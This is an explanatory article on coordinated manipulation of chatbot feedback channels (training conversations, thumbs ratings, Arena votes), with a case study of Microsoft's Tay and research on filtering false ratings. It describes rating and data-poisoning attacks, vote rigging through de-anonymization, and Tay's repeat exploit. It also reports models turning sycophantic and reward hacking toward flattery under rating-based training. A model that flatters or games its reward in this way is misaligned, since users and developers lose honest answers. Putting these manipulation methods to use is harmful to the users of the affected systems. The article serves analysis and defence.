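# Coordinated manipulation of public feedback channels for deployed AI systems

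## Feedback channels and what counts as coordinated manipulation

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT train them on the public's conversations, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and follow the results of sites where visitors vote for the better of two answers. A feedback channel is any route by which the public's inputs change what a deployed system does for other people or how it ranks against other systems. Coordinated manipulation of a feedback channel happens when many inputs, sent for a shared aim, misstate what their senders think of the system's output. The inputs may come from a group or from one person running many accounts.

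The problem is older than chatbots. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the "shilling" attack, in which someone feeds false data to a recommender system so that it promotes the products the attacker favors. Manipulating a chatbot that learns from user feedback can do more harm than skewing product recommendations. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter language models on simulated user ratings and got them to assert false facts and write insecure code.

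### The three channels

A company can use conversation as a feedback channel by putting a chatbot on a public web page, keeping what visitors type, and later training the chatbot on the transcripts. Meta designed BlenderBot 3 with this in mind and opened it to adults in the United States in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a chatbot can learn from such transcripts. If both sides of a chat are doing the same thing, as in small talk, the bot can learn to imitate the human's lines directly. This doesn't work for an assistant, which should fulfill requests rather than make them. Developers can then use the person's reactions instead, treating an annoyed reply as a sign that the previous answer was bad. Meta planned to train in large batches rather than during the chat, but the paper still warns that some members of the public will be hostile, and cites Microsoft's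 2016 chatbot Tay. This channel is in ordinary commercial use today. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out.

A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer inside a chat product. For example, someone asks for a recipe, gets one with no oven temperature, and clicks thumbs-down. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic has a similar rule for its business customers, whose chats it does not train on by default. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. Removing that link protects the rater, but presumably it also makes it harder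 to notice, at training time, that a single account sent a thousand of the ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which user ratings can affect a model: training and release. In April 2025, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that train ChatGPT, in an update it soon withdrew because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI also looks at ratings when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users, so they can influence whether it releases the model.

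Votes are the third channel. The best-known voting site is Arena, a public leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena, and took its present name in 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, the visitor picks the better answer, and the site reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. From these votes, the site calculates a Bradley-Terry score for each model, chosen so that differences in score best explain which models beat which. Because a visitor can also send a prompt and leave without voting, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) counts interactions, meaning all prompts, separately from votes. The difference matters to a manipulator, who may have to send many prompts before the targeted model appears.

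Conversations and ratings are learning channels, whose inputs change how the system later behaves. Developers rely on them to find out where a model fails, and everyone who uses the next version relies on them too, mostly without knowing it. Arena's votes are a ranking channel, which changes a public list but not the models on it.

Many people rely on Arena's rankings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Google's chief scientist cited a new model's high Arena ranking as proof of its success. They also point out that popular automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard cite their close agreement with Arena as evidence that they are valid. Bad votes on Arena can therefore also harm tests in which the public takes no part. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

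The two kinds of channel overlap. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on its site, to help them improve those models. When it was still called LMArena, it told voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release, but it gave no figure for the size of the effect. Data from a campaign meant only to move a ranking could therefore plausibly end up in a company's training data.

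### How a judgment changes a model

Ratings affect a chatbot through preference tuning, further training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated higher. The model, already trained on a huge body of text and on examples of good answers, writes answers to a set of prompts. Each answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to favor high-scoring answers. There are far too many answers for people to score, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgments to do the scoring. The reward model is useful because it extrapolates to answers no human has seen, but this also means that a false rating on one answer can affect the scores of many similar ones. Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the chatbot using pairs of answers where a person preferred one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization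 uses single thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. The attack that Hillel and colleagues designed worked with both methods. In a commercial product, ratings are one of several training signals. OpenAI, for example, also scores answers for correctness and safety, and the weight it gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

### Three questions

Whether an act counts as coordinated manipulation depends on three questions, and the answer to each has to be yes:

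1. Reach: does the input affect other people's answers or a public ranking?
2. Misstatement: does it misstate the sender's own view of the output?
3. Common aim: do many inputs serve one aim?

Misstatement is the most important part of the definition, because without it nearly any organized public would qualify, including people who coordinate while reporting exactly what they think. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with the formal account of this broader category, "algorithmic collective action", meaning coordinated behavior by users to steer a learning system toward shared goals.

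People can misstate their preferences without malice, simply because doing so gets them a better outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for training a model on the preferences of people who disagree create this incentive. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the behavior that is best for whoever comes off worst. In the paper's example, two people who both report honestly each get an outcome worth 1/2. If the first person exaggerates their preferences, the method switches to a behavior worth 3/4 to them and only 3/8 to the second person, judged by the second person's true preferences.

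### Hard cases

| Case | Reach | Misstatement | Common aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak in a private chat | No, unless the chat feeds training | No | No |
| A bored user clicking at random | Yes | Yes, loosely | No |
| One person with 500 accounts | Yes | Yes, if the votes ignore the answers | Yes |
| Fans who all sincerely prefer one model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users who downvote every answer in protest | Yes | Yes, for answers they found good | Yes |
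| Web pages planted for a chatbot to find | Yes | Hard to apply | Yes |
| A company that tests many variants and publishes the best | Yes | No | No |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and in a private chat it changes only one person's answers. OpenAI keeps its Temporary Chats out of training, as Anthropic does with incognito chats, but an ordinary consumer conversation may well be used for training, depending on the user's settings. A thumbs-up on the rule-breaking answer makes that more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* describes a similar attack, in which a prompt gets the model to produce a false statement about half the time and the user upvotes the false version whenever it appears. Hillel and colleagues needed hundreds of such interactions. One would not amount to a campaign, but someone who sends hundreds is carrying out coordinated manipulation, even when working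 alone.

Bored users who click at random can distort a ranking without meaning to. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 past votes from Chatbot Arena, replaced a tenth of them with random ones, and recomputed the ranking. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. When they instead gave a tenth of the votes to a chosen model, that model rose in all three cases. Votes with a common aim consistently push their target in one direction, but this pattern is visible only in aggregate. A single random vote looks just like an honest vote on a close call, and honest people disagree a lot. Four conscientious students who graded answers to open-ended questions for the same paper agreed with one another very little.

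The definition counts inputs, not people, so one person with 500 accounts is the central case. On Arena, such a person would work out which model wrote which answer (de-anonymization) and vote for the model they favor regardless of what it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* likewise distinguishes genuine voters from adversarial ones by whether they vote based on quality. Because the favored model sometimes gives the better answer, some of the attacker's votes will match an honest judge's choice, and those votes can't be individually identified as adversarial.

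The definition is probably weakest when the owner of the 500 accounts votes honestly. Each vote is then a true report, so the case does not meet the definition's requirement of a misstatement, even though the accounts together misrepresent how many people hold the view. Arena invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, so heavy voting is not in itself an offense there.

Fans who say they prefer one model are taking part in a poll, even if they all arrive on the same afternoon. A group that arrives together to rate, report or vote one way is brigading, which may skew a ranking badly even if no vote is false. Loyalty to a model is different from a judgment of one answer, and on a site that hides the models' names, an honest voter can only give the judgment. In pop music, devotion easily leads fans to send false signals. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms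 Together*, spent two years following 43 organizers from Chinese fan clubs, who direct very large numbers of ordinary fans. One fan tactic is to play an idol's songs repeatedly with the sound off, which registers devotion as listening. In 2023 the South Korean streaming service Melon stopped counting muted plays. AI fans who de-anonymize the answers and vote for their favorite model regardless would similarly be registering loyalty as a judgment of the answers.

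Protest downvotes meet all three conditions if the protesters mark down answers they would otherwise have accepted. "Manipulation" here describes the feedback signal, whether or not the protest is justified. Vincent and colleagues argue that the public should use its data as leverage over technology companies, and they discuss deliberately false data as one means of doing so. It can be unclear whether protest downvotes misstate what people think, because someone angry at a new model may sincerely find everything it writes worse.

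Users can also protest without sending false signals. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users, who objected loudly enough that the company restored it within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in that campaign. People wrote that they wanted the old model back and apparently meant it, though Lai cautions that people write such posts for an audience. Lai did not collect ratings, so the study is not evidence for or against a thumbs-down campaign.

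A developer may collect planted web pages as training text, or a chatbot may find them in a live search, as BlenderBot 3 could. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the first route, a form of poisoning, in which an attacker places false data in a training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The paper estimates that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished training set. An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to land 250 poisoned documents, a number that earlier research had found sufficient. Planted pages clearly have reach and a common aim, but a web page does not judge any output, so there is no clear answer to whether it misstates a judgment. Planted pages are best treated as a separate but related practice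 that shares some of the mechanics of coordinated manipulation.

Arena allows a company to test many variants and publish the best. The company does this deliberately, but the people voting on its variants don't share its aim and are voting honestly. The ranking can still be unfair or misleading because of the selection afterward, or because the model people voted on differs from the one they can get. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to suit human preferences.

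### Three grades of evidence

An event is documented if the operator has confirmed it or outsiders can check it in public records. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update is documented. In its own early assessment, the company said ratings probably helped push the model toward flattery. That assessment describes ordinary users clicking on what they liked, without a coordinated campaign.

A claim of manipulation is unconfirmed if neither the operator nor any public record supports it. Denials need similar care because an operator may not have noticed every attempt. For example, Chatbot Arena stated in a note printed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

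In a simulation, researchers feed false inputs to a copy of a system, to a store of old votes, or to a model of their own. Simulations can show how many false inputs would be enough under stated conditions, and those conditions matter as much as the number. The same paper's estimate that roughly a thousand votes would shift a model's rank comes from an offline copy of the leaderboard and assumes no bot protection or similar defenses. In one of the main experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were false, but the proportion in a large company's training data could be very different. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites.

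A single paper can contain more than one grade of evidence. On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to the live Chatbot Arena and got votes past its bot checks, choosing "tie" every time to avoid disturbing the ranking. This is a documented event, and it shows that a program could vote on the site that day. They simulated the rank changes they report by rerunning old votes with some of them altered.

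## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. It is still the standard example of the public corrupting a chatbot through conversation. There is good evidence that people abused the bot and that some of them organized to do it. There is much weaker evidence that Tay learned anything from them, although the usual story is that trolls taught it to be a Nazi. Whether it learned matters because a bot that only repeats what people tell it to repeat has no learning channel to manipulate.

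### From the launch to the second shutdown

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to research conversation. The bot had the persona of a young American woman, told jokes, played games and commented on photos people sent it. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the promise on the bot's official website: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote afterward that the company had expected the AI to get better as more people talked to it, and that Twitter was the logical place to find them.

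Tay made harmless jokes for a few hours. Then someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Tay soon praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, put Tay's output at more than 93,000 tweets, or almost a hundred a minute while it was online.

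Microsoft gave more than one explanation. In a statement that Fortune (2016) reported on March 24, the company described the posts as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In another statement that day, carried by Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills." On March 25, Lee apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay," and that the bot would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

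Tay returned five days later, when Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" the account during testing (Bolton, 2016, *TayTweets*). Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. According to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, the bot seemed to be talking to itself as well as to other accounts, which would explain the loop. Microsoft made the profile private. This second failure looks like an ordinary software fault, with no campaign behind it.

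### Echoes and unprompted replies

Many of Tay's worst posts came from a function that anyone could use. A user wrote "repeat after me," Tay agreed, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it under its own name. The user could then screenshot only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the words. *Repeat After Me* (2016), by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, describes this sequence. Ottenheimer says he analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation, but he gives no count and describes the examples he published as a small, non-random sample. The technology site The Verge, which he quotes, also searched Tay's tweets and concluded only that "many" of the nastiest were copies.

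Trolls misused at least one other built-in feature. Tay could circle a face in a photo and post a message over it, and BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows it doing this with a picture of Hitler that someone sent. Neither trick requires the bot to learn anything, so after one user gets an offensive post out of it, the next person who asks about music may well get the same answer as before.

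Some replies don't fit this pattern. In the best-known one, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum uses this reply as its example of language that Tay had "internalized" from the trolls and then repeated unprompted. When someone asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay replied "It was made up," according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes an offensive reply to a reporter who had done little to provoke it.

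So Tay could produce offensive text without dictation, but it's unclear where the text came from. Trolls may have supplied it that day, or it may have been in the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, since people were arguing online about Hitler and atheism long before 2016. The Gervais sentence is close to nonsense, which suggests mechanical recombination of associated words more than a line somebody taught the bot. Ottenheimer dismisses it as an illogical sequence and advises readers to ask for the full thread behind any tweet cited against Tay.

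### Did Tay learn?

Hobson reports that Microsoft said it built Tay using public data that the team had anonymized, modeled, cleaned and filtered, plus material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Both bots could store conversations, search them for a situation like the current one, and rank the possible answers. Users could corrupt a system like this if it adds their messages to its store, because a line that one person typed could then become an answer to someone else.

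It is unclear whether Tay did this during its 16 hours online. Neff and Nagy write that Tay's algorithms replicated the worst of Twitter, but they say that explaining the bot's inner workings is not their goal, and their data are other people's tweets about Tay. The head of the XiaoIce team claimed that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop," but XiaoIce is a different bot, and the claim comes from its own developer.

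Microsoft's website promised that Tay would get smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you." Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's developers saying much the same at the launch, that Tay would get smarter in how it could speak "to you." Read literally, these statements mean only that Tay would adapt to each person separately. A troll who fed it slurs would then make Tay worse for themselves but not for other users.

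As PCWorld noted at the time, Lee didn't explain in his apology how the attack worked, though many people believed that Tay both parroted phrases and absorbed them into its vocabulary. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in the repeat function or the bot learned it. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate at George Mason University, thought it was left over from older software. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he found "repeat after me" and "repeat this" among the rules of ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that matches a user's phrase to a prepared response. When he tried a public version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. He inferred that Tay used ALICE or something similar. That's possible, but he had no access to Tay's code, and a repeat command is obvious enough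 that two teams could write one independently.

The evidence that Tay learned would be stronger if it showed Tay answering the same question worse twelve hours after launch than at launch, or repeating a distinctive phrase from one user's message in an unprompted reply to a stranger. IEEE Spectrum gives no example of either. Outsiders can't easily check, because some of the chats were private and Microsoft deleted the most offensive tweets.

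It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that Tay learned from its attackers. Microsoft intended the bot to learn and at first described its behavior as learning. Tay's echoing of posts that users dictated is much better documented, but it doesn't meet the reach requirement in the definition of coordinated manipulation. Thousands of people saw those posts because Twitter is public, but an echo doesn't change what the bot later tells anyone else. Although Tay is the most famous case of a manipulated learning channel, the incident may have mostly involved echoing rather than learning.

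### How coordinated was the attack?

People on message boards did organize. Besides the 4chan post that IEEE Spectrum describes, Neff and Nagy cite a reporter, Chiel, who found users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, swapping screenshots of their private chats with Tay and explaining how to make it repeat racist statements. These users shared a target, a method and an aim. They also misrepresented how people talk, at least to a system that treats incoming messages as samples of normal speech, because they chose the most offensive language they could think of.

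It is harder to say how much of the abuse they were responsible for. According to IEEE Spectrum, the call on 4chan came before the exploit, while Walker writes that people found the repeat function before the message-board users joined in. Both accounts seem partly right. The first thread about Tay on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, opened at 11 a.m. on launch day, and the board's users spent the next several hours goading the bot more or less at random. A Twitter user discovered the repeat function by chance at about 4:50 p.m., and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/.

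According to BuzzFeed News, participation then grew as people noticed that Tay would say almost anything and tried it themselves, and as word spread on the boards. Someone who sees a funny screenshot and copies the trick has not joined a campaign in any strong sense. The trick was also so easy that a small number of people could have produced most of the posts that made the news.

Microsoft had the messages, accounts and times, so it could presumably have separated the organizers from the onlookers. Lee's post does not include the number of accounts involved or the share of the abuse that came from the boards. The coordination is documented, but Microsoft is the only source for the implication that the coordinating group caused most of the damage. The company had a reason to prefer this version, because calling the incident an "attack" directs attention to the attackers.

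### An overlooked vulnerability or a bad design

Lee said in Microsoft's defense that the company had implemented filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." He took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Critics replied that it was easy to foresee. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, wrote that if people can teach your bot to be racist, you have designed it badly, and that releasing it on a site with Twitter's history of harassment was a large oversight. Quinn argued that designers have failed if they never ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was milder. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she says Microsoft should have known better, since the state of the art was already higher, but gives it credit for taking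 responsibility for the mistake.

Tay had prepared answers on at least one sensitive subject, the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold. Yet Fortune reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filter for racist labels and common expletives. Checking Tay's words before they were posted would have stopped many of the dictated messages, however users had prompted them. People could still have evaded the check by misspelling a slur or denying a genocide in polite language.

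Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the most developed criticism in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that developers of learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, can't be confident about how it will behave after release. Developers should therefore expect behavior they did not anticipate, and "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse." Lee apologized for failing to predict one attack, but on this view the real error was releasing an unpredictable program to a public that had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

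Miller and colleagues want developers to start with volunteers in a controlled setting, submit to something like the review boards that oversee research on people, and be open about what they don't know. They say Microsoft should at least have had people monitoring Tay for its first 24 hours. They claim that the public would then have seen none of the offensive posts, and that the attackers, seeing no result, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. This seems optimistic, because Tay posted almost a hundred tweets a minute, and reading each one before it went out would have required a large staff or a much slower bot. But a few people sampling the feed could surely have noticed the problem early and switched Tay off.

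Their argument also assumes that the problem was learning. If the repeat function caused most of the damage and Microsoft had built it in, then the problem was a fixed feature that ordinary testing should have caught. Thomas takes this view and blames poor quality control. This explanation is arguably worse for Microsoft than the learning one, because it is easy to foresee that strangers will abuse a bot that repeats anything. Lee's remark that engineers were fixing a "specific vulnerability" fits this explanation slightly better, although he could have meant either. The argument for monitoring holds under both explanations.

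Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions, which treated Tay either as the victim of bad people or as a sign of dangerous technology. They find neither satisfying and argue that the bot's behavior came from its designers, its code and its users together. This seems right as a description but is less helpful for assigning responsibility, since Microsoft chose the design, the code and the website, and could have changed any of them before launch.

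### The comparison with XiaoIce

Microsoft was confident in Tay partly because of its experience with XiaoIce, which it had released in China in 2014. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, while Neff and Nagy report 20 million registered users. It had not caused a comparable scandal, and some journalists concluded that Chinese users were nicer to it.

In a post-mortem for Ars Technica, Peter Bright suggested that XiaoIce behaved well because censors and automatic controls restrict speech on Chinese social media, and people hold back for fear of losing their accounts. He wrote that you couldn't teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the messages would disappear. This was an intuition that Bright did not test. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes him and adds that a bot's artificial voice may be less jarring to people who regularly have to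 censor their own conversations. If this explanation is right, XiaoIce's good behavior is weak evidence that it was well designed.

Neff and Nagy also point out that the Chinese networks are less public. I find this explanation at least as convincing as censorship, since a prank on Twitter has an immediate audience, unlike one in a private chat.

The comparison can't separate these explanations because users, language, laws and audience all differed. The censorship that might prevent offensive exchanges would also remove the evidence of them. Lee also mentions lessons from Japan, where the state has no comparable system of censorship, but gives no details. Still, if the two bots did share their core technology, XiaoIce's record helps to explain why Microsoft was caught off guard, since the company had learned little from years of use in one setting about how the technology would fare in the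 other.

### After Tay

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, appeared later in 2016 and ran until 2019. It avoided politics and religion, and left the conversation if someone kept pressing. This limited what users could get it to talk about, but also made it useless for many harmless conversations.

Pandorabots, the company behind the chatbot Mitsuku, instead controlled what its bots could learn. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2018), its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said that the bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they would retain for everyone. She said that trolls had organized on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku and failed. This is the company's own account, but it is clear how the safeguard would work, since a troll could spoil only his own chat unless a supervisor approved the material.

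Most later chatbots, like BlenderBot 3, do not learn live from public conversation, so developers can filter the transcripts and test a new version before releasing it. This makes an attack like the one on Tay much harder to run. Tay's trolls saw the result of each message within seconds and could tell a message board what worked. Someone who plants false data in a future training set has to wait, and may never find out whether the developer threw it away. The delay also gives the developer time to look for a coordinated campaign. But false data that gets past the checks can affect the answers of a model that everyone uses, and developers can't remove it as easily as they can delete a tweet.

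## How thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change a model

A thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI stores it with other ratings, and it affects other people only if OpenAI later trains a new version on those ratings or consults them before a release. If a group wants to change a chatbot with ratings, its ratings must therefore pass through several stages that outsiders can't see. Companies publish a fair amount about how they collect ratings, but very little about the later stages.

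### From a click to an update

When someone rates an answer, the product logs the rating and its context. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer site AI Studio, lists the rating, any written comment, the prompts and responses, uploaded files, and the model and its settings. If the user was choosing between two answers, Google stores both. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users of the consumer app must sign in to rate an answer, and Google receives the conversation with the rating. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the whole conversation. An attacker can therefore supply prompts as well as ratings.

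The developer then has to clean the data. At Google, trained reviewers read Gemini feedback, and the company keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic also removes the link to the user and does not combine a rating with the same person's other chats. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. These measures protect privacy, but none of the three companies describes a check for coordinated ratings in these policies. That is weak evidence that they have no such check, because a company that had one would have good reason to keep the details secret.

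The developer pools the ratings and either trains the chatbot on them directly or uses them to fit a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built on "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. Across ten past updates, the rate of Love reactions it predicted had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate that real users gave. The paper still advises against relying on the reward model's score alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

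*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial production, reports that a model of thumbs-up clicks mostly agreed with the main reward model about which chatbot was better. But the paper also identifies several ways a chatbot trained to maximize predicted thumbs-up could raise its score without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. Users seldom rate a clarifying question and save the thumbs-up for the final answer, so the score favors long answers over useful questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the score favors flattery. And because the ratio of likes to dislikes differs a lot between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, a reward model can predict ratings well just by recognizing the activity.

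The team therefore uses predicted ratings only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, and doesn't train on them directly. The effect of false ratings depends heavily on design choices like this one. For the same effort, a campaign would probably achieve much less against a product that uses ratings this way than against one that trains on them directly, and the campaigners couldn't tell which kind of product they were targeting.

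Finally, the developer trains and tests the new version. According to OpenAI, each ChatGPT update combines many adjustments that staff have tested separately. Even if the chatbot's recipes start to include oven temperatures, the person who clicked thumbs-down can't know whether the click contributed to the change.

### What BlenderBot 3's users clicked

Companies rarely release their users' ratings. The best public record comes from Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3. Each of its messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical."

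In the first data that Shuster and colleagues report, users rated only 6.6% of 15,088 messages from the smaller version of the bot and 7.0% of 9,197 messages from the larger one. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, then reviewed a sample of the rated messages and agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

Those two figures don't establish that dislikes are more trustworthy than likes. Shuster and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message and counted it as disliked if even one of them disliked it, which makes a user's dislike easier to confirm than a like. They also didn't know how much of the disagreement came from hostile users and how much from ordinary differences of taste.

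*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a much larger set of about 2.8 million bot messages from August to November 2022. The share of messages that users rated had fallen to about 4%, and only 31% of users ever rated anything. The crowdworkers, this time deciding by majority vote, called 90% of the liked messages good, but they also called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, so a like gave the developers rather little information about a message's quality.

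Dislikes carried more information, but they were noisy too. Crowdworkers thought 53% of the messages users had marked as nonsensical were good, as were 38% of those marked as off topic. If sincere users and neutral judges disagree this often, a developer can't assume a rating is false just because it looks wrong.

### Why sparse ratings matter

An organized group has more influence when few other users leave ratings. Suppose users have 20,000 turns of conversation with a chatbot about one topic, such as a disputed election in a small country, and rate 7% of them, which gives 1,400 ratings. If 300 people then agree to leave five ratings each on the topic, their 1,500 ratings make up 52% of the new total of 2,900.

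BlenderBot 3's users split roughly evenly between likes and dislikes. If the ordinary users here had done the same and the group clicked only thumbs-down, dislikes would rise from 50% to 76% of ratings. At the 4% rating rate in Meta's later data, ordinary users would have left only 800 ratings, and the group would account for 65% of the total. If everyone rated every answer, the group's 1,500 clicks would make up only 7%.

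The group would be very hard to see in product-wide figures. A chatbot with two million turns would collect 140,000 ordinary ratings at the same 7% rate, and the group's clicks would be about 1% of the total. The group needs roughly as many ratings on a topic as everyone else has left, so the tactic quickly gets harder on popular topics.

The arithmetic gives only the share of ratings, assuming that the developer counts every rating equally and filters none out. It doesn't show how far a majority of ratings would move the model's answers.

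### Helpers and trolls

Meta's researchers expected some of BlenderBot 3's users to lie, and they tested filters for false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) took messages that crowdworkers had labeled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were "helpers," who kept the correct labels, and half were "trolls," who flipped 80% of theirs. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the resulting labels to recognize unsafe messages.

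The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls. Perfectly removing the trolls' data would have lowered it only to 8%, because there was less data left to learn from.

The filters all rely on cross-checking. The software sets aside part of the data, trains a model on the rest, and looks for labels in the set-aside part that the model disagrees with. Ju and colleagues compared several ways of acting on the disagreements:

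| Method | Error with half trolls | Error with helpers only |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 4% |
| Drop each suspicious label | 19% | 5% |
| Drop every label from suspicious users | 23% | 6% |
| Drop the most suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% | 5% |

The combined method works best because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly. A single odd label could be an honest mistake, but someone who gives eight odd labels out of ten is probably not making honest mistakes. Dropping every label from suspicious users did worse than dropping individual labels, because even these trolls labeled some messages correctly. Only 54% of the examples flagged by the best filter should have been flagged.

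No filter worked against "gaslight trolls", who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, with no swear words for instance, and labeled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter. No filter lowered it, and most raised it, to as much as 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labeled examples of such messages, which left the cross-check with no honest labels to compare with the trolls' labels.

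A campaign on a neglected topic could create the same difficulty. In the election example, the group supplies most of the ratings, so a model trained on the pooled data might well treat the group's view as normal and flag the honest minority as trolls. Ju and colleagues did not test this, and their simulated trolls did not coordinate, but it seems to follow from how the filters work. If so, a filter tuned on trolls acting independently could do badly against an organized group.

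Xu and colleagues later applied a user-level filter to the real ratings. They trained a reward model to predict whether a bot message was good, and tested it on messages about which three crowdworkers all agreed. When trained on the raw public ratings, the model was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model trained on other data raised this slightly, to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments did better (88.8%) than one trained on about 94,000 public ratings, but the test somewhat favors the first model because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers.

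The researchers also found that rudeness does not reliably indicate dishonest feedback. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of all conversations met that threshold. Much of the feedback in those conversations still seems to have been sincere. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in them, compared with 77% of the unrated ones. A developer who discards ratings from everyone who insults the bot would lose some useful data and still keep ratings from polite attackers.

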